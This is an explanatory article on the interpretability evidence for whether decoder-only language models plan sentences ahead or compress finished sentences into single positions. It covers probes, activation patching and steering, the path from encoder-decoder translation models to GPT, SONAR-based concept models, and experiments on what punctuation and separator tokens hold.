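# Do decoder-only language models plan whole sentences? The interpretability evidence and its limits

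## The claim and the parts of a language model it concerns

Decoder-only language models are the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most of their training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. Because their sentences stay coherent over many tokens, some people infer that a model plans a sentence before writing it, or that it stores the meaning of a sentence in a compact internal form. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, test these ideas by reading, and sometimes altering, a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it writes.

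Suppose a user asks for a bird that hunts at night, and the model writes "An owl hunts at night." The choice of "an" depends on the next word, so a model that reliably writes "an" before "owl" must have something in its activations, before it writes anything, that favours a noun starting with a vowel sound. It needs only a good guess about that noun to begin, because it can copy "hunts at night" from the user's question when it gets there. A model that had planned the whole sentence would write the same five words, so the output alone can't show whether the model planned the sentence or only anticipated the noun.

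### From one token to the next

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling) as

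h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, Attn is the output of the layer's attention step, and MLP is the output of a small feed-forward network. Since every component only adds to the stream, the vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The model computes a separate stream for each token's position in the text.

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at a position. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the key as an index to the information at that position, the value as the information itself, and the query as an implicit question about the earlier text. To update position t, the head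 compares the query at t with the key at every position s up to and including t, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

weight(t, s) = softmax over s ≤ t of (q(t) · k(s) / √d)

where d is the number of entries in each key. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the stream at t. The condition s ≤ t is what makes the model decoder-only in practice: no position ever sees a later one.

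After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again for the new position. It doesn't rerun them for earlier positions because it stores their keys and values in the KV cache, which each new position reads. In Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links feeding the prediction made at the 101st token (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying a vector of 128 numbers.

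This arrangement limits where a plan could be stored. Once the model has processed a position, the activations there never change, and the model has no separate memory that it carries from token to token. If a plan for the owl sentence forms at the question mark, later positions must either retrieve it through the stored keys and values or recompute it from the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues formally that keys and values carry no information beyond the residual stream from which the model computes them. In many planning experiments, researchers therefore read or change the residual stream at a single position. However, an edit after layer 30 changes only the keys and values computed in the layers above 30, so later positions can still use the unedited ones from the lower layers.

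### Two claims about whole sentences

A sentence-level plan is an internal state, present before the model writes a sentence, that fixes much of the sentence's content and influences the words leading to that content. A compressed meaning state is a single vector, or a few, that holds the meaning of a whole sentence already in the text, in place of its separate tokens. People who say a model "has the whole sentence in mind" may mean either. The idea of a compressed meaning state is often based on the transformer's origin in encoder-decoder translation systems.

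Evidence that a model compresses one sentence is not evidence that it plans the next, or vice versa. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, describes small classifiers that recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from a language model's activations at the full stop. This is only partial evidence of compression, because the keys and values of the separate words remain in the cache and the model need not rely on the full stop instead. It is not evidence that the model has settled anything about the next sentence by that point.

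In an experiment, information about the text so far is easy to mistake for information about upcoming text, because the upcoming text depends on the text so far. A state that only summarises a question about night-hunting birds would let an observer predict "owl" fairly well, even if the state contained no answer. Careful researchers guard against this with a text-only baseline, which predicts the upcoming words from the text so far. If the baseline does as well as a predictor with access to the activations, then the activations have revealed nothing more than the text did.

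### What would count as a plan

The weakest evidence is that upcoming text is decodable, meaning that an outside tool can read it from the activations whether or not the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this falls well short of planning. They imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Because the sequence is regular, a tool could probably predict many tokens ahead from the activations, even though the model need only add two to the last number each time.

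Hanna and Ameisen instead define planning causally. In forward planning, an internal state causes the model to write a particular word or concept later. If the model has read n tokens, the state must cause a token t at position n + k, with k greater than 1, which excludes ordinary next-token prediction. An experimenter can test for this by changing the state and checking whether the later word changes. In backward planning, the same state also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

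Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin." At the position of "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation would stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would count as forward planning, but the model can predict the intervening "is" without any information about which city comes next. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant," the article depends on the noun. If a state representing "accountant" leads the model to write "an", the planned noun has influenced the choice of an earlier word.

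The Austin sentence cannot show whether a model plans backward, so it should not count as a failed test. Only one word fits naturally between the state and the city, so a model would write the same thing whether or not it worked back from its goal. A useful test needs a goal that affects the wording, which is why articles and rhymes appear so often in this literature.

Even a clear case of backward planning can be very local. Choosing the article "an" requires anticipating only the next word. A planned rhyme may extend to the end of a line, but it fixes only one word, or just a sound, and leaves open what the line asserts. Evidence for a whole-sentence plan would require changing an internal state before the first word and finding that the main content words shift together into a different, coherent sentence. Hanna and Ameisen report an intermediate case in Qwen-3 14B, where a few features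 (directions or units in the activations that respond to one recognisable concept) may plan for short phrases such as "in the night", but not for whole lines.

Other researchers use the same vocabulary differently, which makes headlines about "planning" hard to compare. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define forward planning as creating early representations that encode properties of a later goal word, and backward planning as any use of those representations in generating the words before it. They call planning "successful" only when the representations help cause the goal word and the words in between make it more likely. This is close to what Hanna and Ameisen require before they call something planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) use separate terms for decoding and causation. A "planning-compatible representation" is one from which a tool can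 read the later word, and a "causally active planning site" is a position and layer where swapping the activations redirects the output. Finding such a site establishes forward planning but doesn't show whether the words in between have adapted.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from another model's activations. To probe for the owl, they would run the language model on many questions about birds, record the residual stream at each question mark, note which bird the model then named, and fit the probe to those pairs. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a prediction: ŷ = g(Wh + b). If its predictions are accurate on new questions, the bird is decodable from that position.

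The probe itself may have worked out the bird. The activations are a function of the text so far. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve that text, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. It could learn that questions about night hunting go with owls and return an answer that the language model never computed. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", a phrase that *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) applies to machine learning. An outside decoder may recover objects from activity in the retina, but that does not mean the retina recognises them.

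Hewitt and Liang measured how much probes can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which a probe could predict well only by memorising, and compared the results with real part-of-speech tagging. The activations came from ELMo, a language model older than today's chat systems. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. The linear probe's score on the real tags is therefore much stronger evidence about ELMo, though scoring 71 per cent on random tags still takes a lot of memorising.

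A well-behaved probe can also recover information that the model contains but does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors. When a similar network started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent.

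Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in modern language models. They asked models to continue a story with one sentence introducing a new animal, and used a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token. On Llama-3 8B the probe did well in every layer but the first, with F1 scores (a measure combining precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then swapped the activations at that token between prompts that led to different animals. In every model they tested, the animal from the other prompt appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Other positions may have held the information as well, so the result does not rule out a plan somewhere in the model. It does show that a good probe score at one position is weak evidence that the model's output depends on the activations there.

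Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) avoid using a trained probe, which could learn the answer itself. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, they compress groups of activations into discrete codes and measure how much the codes for the prompt have in common with the codes for later text. They find that the horizon, the distance ahead at which information about coming text is present, depends on the task. Their method still measures association, and they say they do not take it as a direct measure of planning. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that other methods can test. Low probe scores also call for caution, since they may only mean that the probe was too simple.

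### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the matching activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second but overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark that the model used. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. For example, swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the prompt's language.

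To test for planning, the experimenter patches activations before the sentence begins and checks the effect some words later. If activations from a question about a robin turn the owl answer into a robin answer, the patched position meets the test for forward planning. Evidence of backward planning has to come from words after the first, because the model computes the first word directly from the activations at the end of the prompt. Replacing those activations at every layer will turn "An" into "A" whether or not there was any plan.

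The direction of the swap also determines what patching tests. Patching an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results can differ. If the behaviour requires two components, restoring only one will not produce it, whereas if either component is enough, the behaviour will survive breaking one. A backup component may also compensate for the one that was changed, so an unchanged output is weaker evidence that the relevant information was elsewhere than *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, suggests. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

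A plan with copies at several positions would be hard to detect by patching one place at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that this method generally cannot reveal whether an effect would stay the same if another part of the model changed. How much this matters varies. When they intervened on two parts together in one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its usual size in the median run.

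Some experiments change a vector along only one direction, to isolate a single concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that this can produce an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes their toy example, a network whose state has three numbers. An input x gives the state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The second number is normally zero, so the output equals x and depends only on the third number. If we patch in the state from a second input, larger by δ, only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the first and second numbers each rise by δ/2. The output then rises by 2 × δ/2 = δ, as if the input had changed. But the patch produces this rise through the second number, which normally has no effect, and leaves the third unchanged. Replacing the whole vector with one the model produced elsewhere avoids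 this particular illusion, but also replaces everything else the vector holds.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change the model's output in an intended way. To change a couplet's rhyme from one with "sick" to one with "pain", Maar and colleagues average the activations at one token position over many opening lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick". They add 1.5 times the difference at that position, and the model then writes the second line. Experimenters can also use steering to test backward planning, by checking whether the words before the rhyme have changed to suit it. Other researchers steer with individual features, which they find using auxiliary networks such as cross-layer transcoders.

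A failed attempt at steering does not tell us much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the unreliability to how the vectors are built. Each vector averages the differences between individual examples, and when those differences point in inconsistent directions, the average describes none of them well. A successful attempt does not identify the mechanism either. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that a clean separation between two sets of activations predicts how well steering works, but leaves open whether the model uses that separation.

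Maar and colleagues argue that if a position held no representation of a later word, changing that position would not alter the word in a predictable way. This is reasonable up to a point, since steering shows that a signal at that position can affect the model's output, and the averages show that the position carries such a signal in ordinary text. But the steering is 1.5 times as large as the natural difference, and the model might not use the signal at its natural strength. Steering at the last word of the opening line may also simply change the model's representation of that word, which would lead to the new rhyme without a plan.

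## What the encoder-decoder origin does and does not imply

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a machine translation system with two halves: an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Decoder-only models keep just the second half. Some people conclude from this history that a language model must hold whole sentences in its activations, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

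1. To translate a sentence, a system must have its meaning before it starts writing.
2. Researchers built the transformer to translate, so it has an internal state that holds the meaning of a sentence.
3. Decoder-only models descend from that transformer.
4. They therefore hold a state of this kind too.

The family history is accurate. The trouble is with the state, which translation researchers had begun to abandon three years before the transformer appeared.

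### From one vector to one vector per word

A system that fits the argument did exist. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated English into French with two LSTMs, which are networks that process one word at a time and update a fixed-size internal state after each. The first LSTM read the English sentence and passed on only its final state, v. The second wrote the French, with probability

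p(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each French word therefore depended on v and on the French words before it. The state v contained 8,000 numbers whether the source sentence had five words or fifty, and it was the decoder's only source of information about that sentence, so it was a compressed meaning state in the full sense.

Sutskever and colleagues argued that training a network to translate helps such a vector capture meaning, because a translation is close to a paraphrase. When they plotted the vectors for a few phrases, active and passive versions of the same statement landed near each other, while phrases that differed in who did what to whom landed farther apart. A group of five of their networks scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system.

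Another of their results fits less well with the idea that the encoder neatly stores a sentence's meaning. Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. They had no complete explanation, but they pointed out that reversal puts the first English words next to the first French ones, which makes the connection between them easier to learn. If they are right, the network's success depended partly on how many steps it had to retain particular words.

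In the same year, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, proposed that the single vector was a bottleneck. Their encoder kept a separate vector hⱼ for every source word, made of 1,000 numbers from a network reading forwards and 1,000 from a network reading backwards. Before writing the i-th French word, the decoder gave each source word a weight αᵢⱼ and added up the vectors in those proportions:

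cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

This was an early form of attention. With training on sentences of up to 50 words, the new system scored 26.75 BLEU, compared with 17.82 for a single-vector system trained in the same way. The single-vector system did much worse on long sentences. One test sentence defined an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The single-vector system translated the first half correctly but ended with "en fonction de son état de santé" ("depending on his state of health").

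A single vector can still work. The best single network of Sutskever and colleagues handled long sentences well and scored 30.6, higher than the 28.45 that Bahdanau and colleagues reached after longer training. The Sutskever network's vector was eight times as large as the one in the single-vector system that Bahdanau and colleagues tested, but the two teams' systems also differed in other ways.

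In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues replaced the recurrent networks with attention and called the result the transformer. They kept the separate vectors. Their encoder turns n source tokens into n vectors of 512 numbers each, every position in the decoder can attend to all of them, and no component combines them into a single vector for the sentence. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018) had to add an attention step after the last encoder layer to get a fixed-size sentence representation out of a transformer. So although Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer with translation in mind (they also tested it on parsing English sentences), the design doesn't include the state that the argument attributes to it.

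### Does translation need the whole meaning first?

A translator needs access to the source sentence, but that doesn't mean it must understand the whole sentence before writing the first word. Bahdanau and colleagues found from their attention weights that the decoder moved through the English sentence largely in order. The exceptions they describe were local. To produce "zone économique européenne" from "European Economic Area", the decoder jumped ahead to "Area" and then worked back one word at a time. Each word's vector also carried some information about the rest of the sentence, so the system wasn't translating words in isolation, but it could translate much of the sentence phrase by phrase.

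Their example of "the man" is relevant to planning because the French for "the" can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the next word, just as English "an" depends on "owl". The system correctly wrote "l'" before "homme", and its attention as it did so covered both "the" and "man". The decoder could choose the article without planning the noun, because the noun's meaning was already in the input, one word further along. A chat model answering a question about night-hunting birds has to supply "owl" itself, so a translation model's correct articles are poor evidence about what the chat model does.

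### Dropping the encoder

Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, wanted a network to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its source documents. They removed the encoder and joined the input tokens m and output tokens y into one sequence with a separator δ between them:

(m₁, …, mₙ, δ, y₁, …, yₖ)

They then trained the decoder to predict every next token in this sequence, including those in the source documents. When the network writes a summary, it attends to both the documents and what it has written so far.

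Liu and colleagues removed the encoder for practical reasons. Doing so nearly halved the number of parameters, and they suspected that the encoder and decoder were learning the same things when the input and output were in the same language. The encoder-decoder version worked best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of input and failed to learn at 2,000. The decoder-only version kept improving up to 4,000, where their graphics cards ran out of memory. Its summaries still scored slightly lower on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, with 33.6 at its longest input against 34.2 for the encoder-decoder. The score rose to 38.8 only after they changed the attention to save memory and added capacity.

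OpenAI's first GPT model followed a few months later. *GPT* (2018), a set of notes on OpenAI's original paper, describes a stack of transformer decoder layers whose first stage of training was ordinary language modelling on more than 7,000 unpublished books. For each token uᵢ, training increased

log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where k is the number of earlier tokens that the model can see. This training involved no source sentence and no translation. GPT took over a design from the translation transformer, and what it learned came from books. If training on translation had taught the 2017 model to summarise sentences internally, that skill would have been in its weights, which GPT did not receive.

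### What a prompt has in common with an encoded source

The inheritance argument is right that a prompt serves much of the purpose of an encoded source sentence. When a decoder-only model translates a text, the positions where it writes the translation attend to the stored keys and values of the source. *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (2019) shows that this substitution can work well. After training on only 3,000 examples, a single language model that attended to the article directly instead of through an encoder scored 13.1 on ROUGE-2, while encoder-decoder networks built from pre-trained parts scored 2.3. The paper attributes the difference to pre-training, which had already covered all of the single model's parameters, including those that govern attention to the source.

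In an encoder, the vector for the first word of a sentence can reflect the last word. A decoder-only model computes each vector from only the current and earlier words, so only vectors at or after the end of a sentence can reflect all of it. This is why researchers looking for sentence summaries often examine full stops.

A larger gap in the argument is that the encoder in all these translation systems processed the source sentence, while the decoder wrote the translation one word at a time without any stored representation of the finished sentence. This hardly matters for translation, because the French has to mean what the English means, so a good summary of the source is nearly a plan for the output. A request for a short story about a lighthouse doesn't contain the story's meaning in this way. Even if decoder-only models had inherited a sentence vector, it would summarise text they have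 read, which leaves open whether they plan the text to come.

### How much a model stores for each sentence

A single summary vector was indispensable in 2014 because the decoder had no other access to the source. Some arithmetic shows how far current models are from that position. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 8 key-value heads per layer for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. A copy of the Llama-3.1-8B configuration file on Hugging Face gives the same figures and adds that each key or value has 128 numbers. For every token, the model therefore stores

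2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536

numbers, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. This is 16 times the size of one residual stream vector. For a 20-token sentence the total is 1,310,720, or 320 times the size.

| System | What the decoder can read | 20-token source | 40-token source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and colleagues | one vector | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | 2,000 numbers per word | 40,000 | 80,000 |
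| Vaswani and colleagues | 512 numbers per token | 10,240 | 20,480 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 numbers per token | 1,310,720 | 2,621,440 |

(The row for Bahdanau and colleagues treats each token as a word.)

These totals overstate how much distinct information the model has, because it computes all the keys and values from the residual stream and many of them will overlap. But they show that the model doesn't have to compress a sentence into one place.

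One vector is large enough to specify a sentence. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) uses Llama-3.1-8B with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 16 bits for each number. Identifying 20 tokens from that vocabulary takes 20 × log₂(128,256), or about 340 bits, and a residual stream vector has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Not all of those bits are usable, since the network has to compute with the vector and small differences get lost, but there is still plenty of room. A decoder-only model could therefore keep a summary of each sentence in a single vector if training made that useful. The architecture's encoder-decoder origin doesn't settle whether any model does this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

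### Models that do have a sentence vector

To put a single vector back into a transformer, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) had to alter the model and train it further. For Meta's *SONAR*, they started from NLLB 1B, a translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers that covers 200 languages. They averaged the encoder's output vectors into one, let the decoder attend only to that average, and trained the result on the same translation data.

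The change made the translations somewhat worse. On a BLEU variant averaged over many languages, SONAR scored 32.7 for translation into English and 21.6 for translation out of it, while the original model scored 35.2 and 24.9. A single vector of 1,024 numbers evidently holds most of the information needed for translation. In one example, SONAR encoded a long sentence about a Canadian professor of medicine and decoded it back into English with every name intact, but "chair" became "chairman", "cautioned" became "warned", and "early days" became "early stages". Duquenne and colleagues caution that a decoder can fill in missing information from learned language patterns, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every detail was in the vector.

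Their comparison of training goals distinguishes storing a sentence's exact words from storing its meaning, which people often conflate. With translation as the only goal, the decoder was poor at repeating a sentence in its own language, scoring 28.6. Adding repetition as an equal goal raised this to 94.6, which is close to word for word, but translation into English fell from 33.2 to 17.6. The vectors also became worse at matching sentences by meaning. The error rate for picking out a sentence's translation from deliberately similar alternatives rose from 19.6 to 65.7 per cent. The network had learned to store the words at the expense of a representation that different languages could share. Recovering a sentence's exact words from one activation vector therefore doesn't show that a probe has found a compressed representation of its meaning.

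SONAR now supports 1,500 written languages and 177 spoken ones, according to *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026), which extends it to images and video. Interpretability researchers have also used SONAR's decoder to read upcoming text from the activations of ordinary language models.

In *Large Concept Models* (2024), Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues built a text generator on SONAR. Their Large Concept Model splits a document into sentences and encodes each as a SONAR vector. A transformer then predicts the vector of the next sentence, and SONAR's decoder turns it into words. This design builds in a sentence-level plan, because the model fixes the vector before the decoder writes the first word, and the sentence's content comes only from that vector.

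Barrault and colleagues first trained the transformer to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the next sentence's actual vector. This worked badly because many different sentences can follow a given text, and the prediction that minimises squared distance is their average, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. They then switched to diffusion, a method from image generation that refines random noise into one of the possible results. They still found predicting the next sentence substantially harder than predicting the next token, partly because a small error in the vector can make it impossible to decode into a valid sentence.

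They scaled the model to 7 billion parameters and compared it with ordinary language models of similar size. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it scored 36.5 on ROUGE-L, slightly above Llama-3.1-8B's 35.0. Its automatic fluency score was much lower than Llama's, at 0.77 against 0.97, although the human-written summaries scored only 0.85. When the model expanded a summary into a longer text, its fluency score dropped to 0.47, compared with 0.84 for Llama. Expansion is the harder test of a model that commits to each sentence in advance, because it requires more invention than summarising.

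Barrault and colleagues also tried planning above the level of the sentence, by training a smaller model to produce, at each paragraph break, an extra vector describing the topic to come. Average coherence rose from 2.74 to 2.82 on a scale of 0 to 5, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Llama-3.1-8B both wrote the topic descriptions used in training and judged the results, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much such plans help.

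"Large Concept Models" bases its case for the design on the claim that current language models lack explicit planning at several levels of abstraction, but it accepts that they may be learning a hierarchy implicitly. The dispute over decoder-only models is about whether they do, and the Large Concept Model's results can't resolve it. The model's weak fluency may come from SONAR or from diffusion, and in either case it isn't evidence of what an ordinary transformer does internally.

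Later designs keep the larger unit but return to word-level training. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, also predict a SONAR vector for each sentence, but they score the prediction by how well the frozen decoder reproduces the actual tokens from it. This removes the need for diffusion, and they report competitive text quality in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) adds a module that works on a sequence shortened by a fixed factor, so its units need not match sentences. Its advantage over a comparable baseline grew as the training sequences lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The paper attributes this to the shorter sequence, which lets the module focus on long-range connections. That would help whether or not ordinary models plan.

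### The two architectures compared again

In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) found it fairly easy to turn Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 into an encoder-decoder model, T5Gemma. This should have been hard if an encoder gave a model some grasp of whole sentences that decoder-only models lack. They copied Gemma 2's weights into both halves of the new model and changed the encoder's attention so that every input position could attend to every other. They also reused the original self-attention weights for the attention that links the two halves. After further training on tens of billions of tokens, T5Gemma matched Gemma 2, which had been trained on 8 trillion.

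After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the converted model was clearly better than the original. The version made from two copies of the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 39.0 for the original. The converted model has twice as many parameters but takes a similar amount of compute to run, because each half handles only part of the text. Its decoder still attends to the encoder's whole output, one vector per token, so these gains don't come from a sentence vector.

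Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both kinds of model from scratch, at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models generally used pre-training compute more efficiently and were much better at tasks they had not been tuned for. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder models matched and sometimes outperformed them. The decoder-only models also improved greatly when the researchers let their input tokens attend to one another in both directions during tuning. Much of an encoder's benefit therefore seems to come from letting each input position use the whole input. The researchers attribute the field's move to decoder-only models mostly to GPT's success, rather than to any failure of encoder-decoder models.

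In their encoder-decoder models, the decoder kept attending to much the same small subset of input tokens as it wrote a long text. Those few positions may have collected information about the text around them, but attention weights alone can't confirm this, since they show only where a model reads from.

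## Whether a finished sentence is compressed into one position

Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn whether a full stop can replace its sentence. Suppose a model has written "An owl hunts at night." and is about to start the next sentence. If the full stop holds a compressed state of the sentence's meaning, the model should continue the text normally after an experimenter deletes the keys and values of the five words and keeps those of the full stop. The continuation should be noticeably worse if the experimenter deletes the full stop's keys and values instead. Several teams have run similar experiments.

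### What punctuation marks hold

Early evidence comes from Tigges and colleagues (2023), who found that language models collect information about sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own. This is a partial summary, since sentiment is close to a single number. A model could store at a comma that a film review has been hostile so far without storing anything there about the film.

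Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether models need punctuation to reason. They trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", to which the answer is true, false or unknown. One layer at a time, they zeroed the activations at every full stop and question mark, or zeroed the activations everywhere else. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of the twelve layers. This held in one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's.

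The GPT-2 result depends heavily on the question mark, which comes after all the facts and the question, so the model may simply be working out its answer there. In the first five layers, the full stops were necessary but not sufficient, so GPT-2 still needed other tokens. Zeroing is also a crude method. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when everything but the question mark was zeroed and badly when only the full stops were, although zeroing the full stops removes far less information. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the remaining words dilute the question mark's signal.

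Their swapping experiment is easier to interpret. They replaced the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" DeepSeek's answer fitted the new sentence about 60 per cent of the time when the swap was made at layer 4, and about 20 per cent at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was hardly any effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping all the sentence's words lost much of its effect by layer 4, as if the information had moved from the words to the full stop. So in some models a full stop carries facts that the model uses. However, these sentences are only three words long, and the Gemma result shows that the mechanism isn't universal.

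Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much earlier text a position retains by trying to rebuild the text from it. They combined a token's activations from every layer into one vector eᵢ and trained a copy of the language model to reproduce everything before that token. Their score is

Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

and a low score means that the earlier text is easy to recover. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns were among the highest.

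Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use these minor words to aggregate memory or meaning. The determiners fit poorly with the idea of a sentence summary, though, because "the" usually comes in the middle of a sentence. If it retains about as much as a full stop, the model gathers information before the sentence ends. Like any powerful probe, the trained copy can also infer much of the text on its own, so recovering the text doesn't show that the token stored all of it.

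They then deleted such tokens from the input. Without punctuation, Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0 to 41.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 38.8 to 35.9 per cent on BABILong, which hides facts in long irrelevant text. Deleting common function words lowered the scores further, to 36.5 and 33.1. But words like "in" and "on" have meanings, and removing them makes a text harder for anyone to follow. When GPT-4o deleted only the tokens it classified as safe to remove, Llama still dropped to 40.3 and 36.0. This controls better for meaning, but the input is still unlike the model's training data, so the drop may not come from lost storage.

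### Keeping the separators and dropping the words

In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) left the text intact but restricted which earlier tokens the model could attend to. They had noticed that Llama-3-8B-Instruct directs a lot of attention to separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks. In their system, each position can attend only to the first few tokens of the text, all earlier separators, and the most recent n tokens. They applied this restriction to the trained model without retraining it, so any information at the separators was already there.

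| What each position can read | GSM8K (maths problems) | MMLU | Cache kept (GSM8K / MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 77.8 | 65.7 | 100% / 100% |
| first 3 tokens, separators, latest 256 | 77.2 | 64.7 | 47% / 45% |
| first 3 tokens, latest 256 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 26% / 38% |
| first 3 tokens, latest 380 | 70.9 | 63.4 | 48% / 53% |

On the maths problems, the model scored over six points higher when it kept the separators than when it used the same amount of memory for additional recent words. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping one token at fixed intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth, and this did much worse than keeping separators.

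These scores are weaker evidence about whether single sentences are compressed than they seem. The latest 256 tokens would cover about a dozen sentences of 20 tokens each, so the model could always attend directly to the sentence it had just finished. The GSM8K prompts also begin with eight worked examples, which must have made up much of the distant text that the model lost. These examples mainly show the model how to answer, and imprecise information about them may be enough for that.

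In a harder test, the model had to find one specific sentence hidden in a long text. The SepLLM version found it in most settings, even though it had discarded the keys and values of the sentence's words and kept only those of any separators. The version without separators could not find it. This is better evidence that separators hold particular content.

Separators aren't the only tokens a model can rely on when others are dropped. Chen and colleagues compared their method, SepLLM, with three others that choose which tokens to keep by estimated importance. With about the same memory, these three scored between 75.8 and 76.5 on GSM8K, close to SepLLM's 77.2, although the gap widened to between two and five points when the answer format was marked more strictly.

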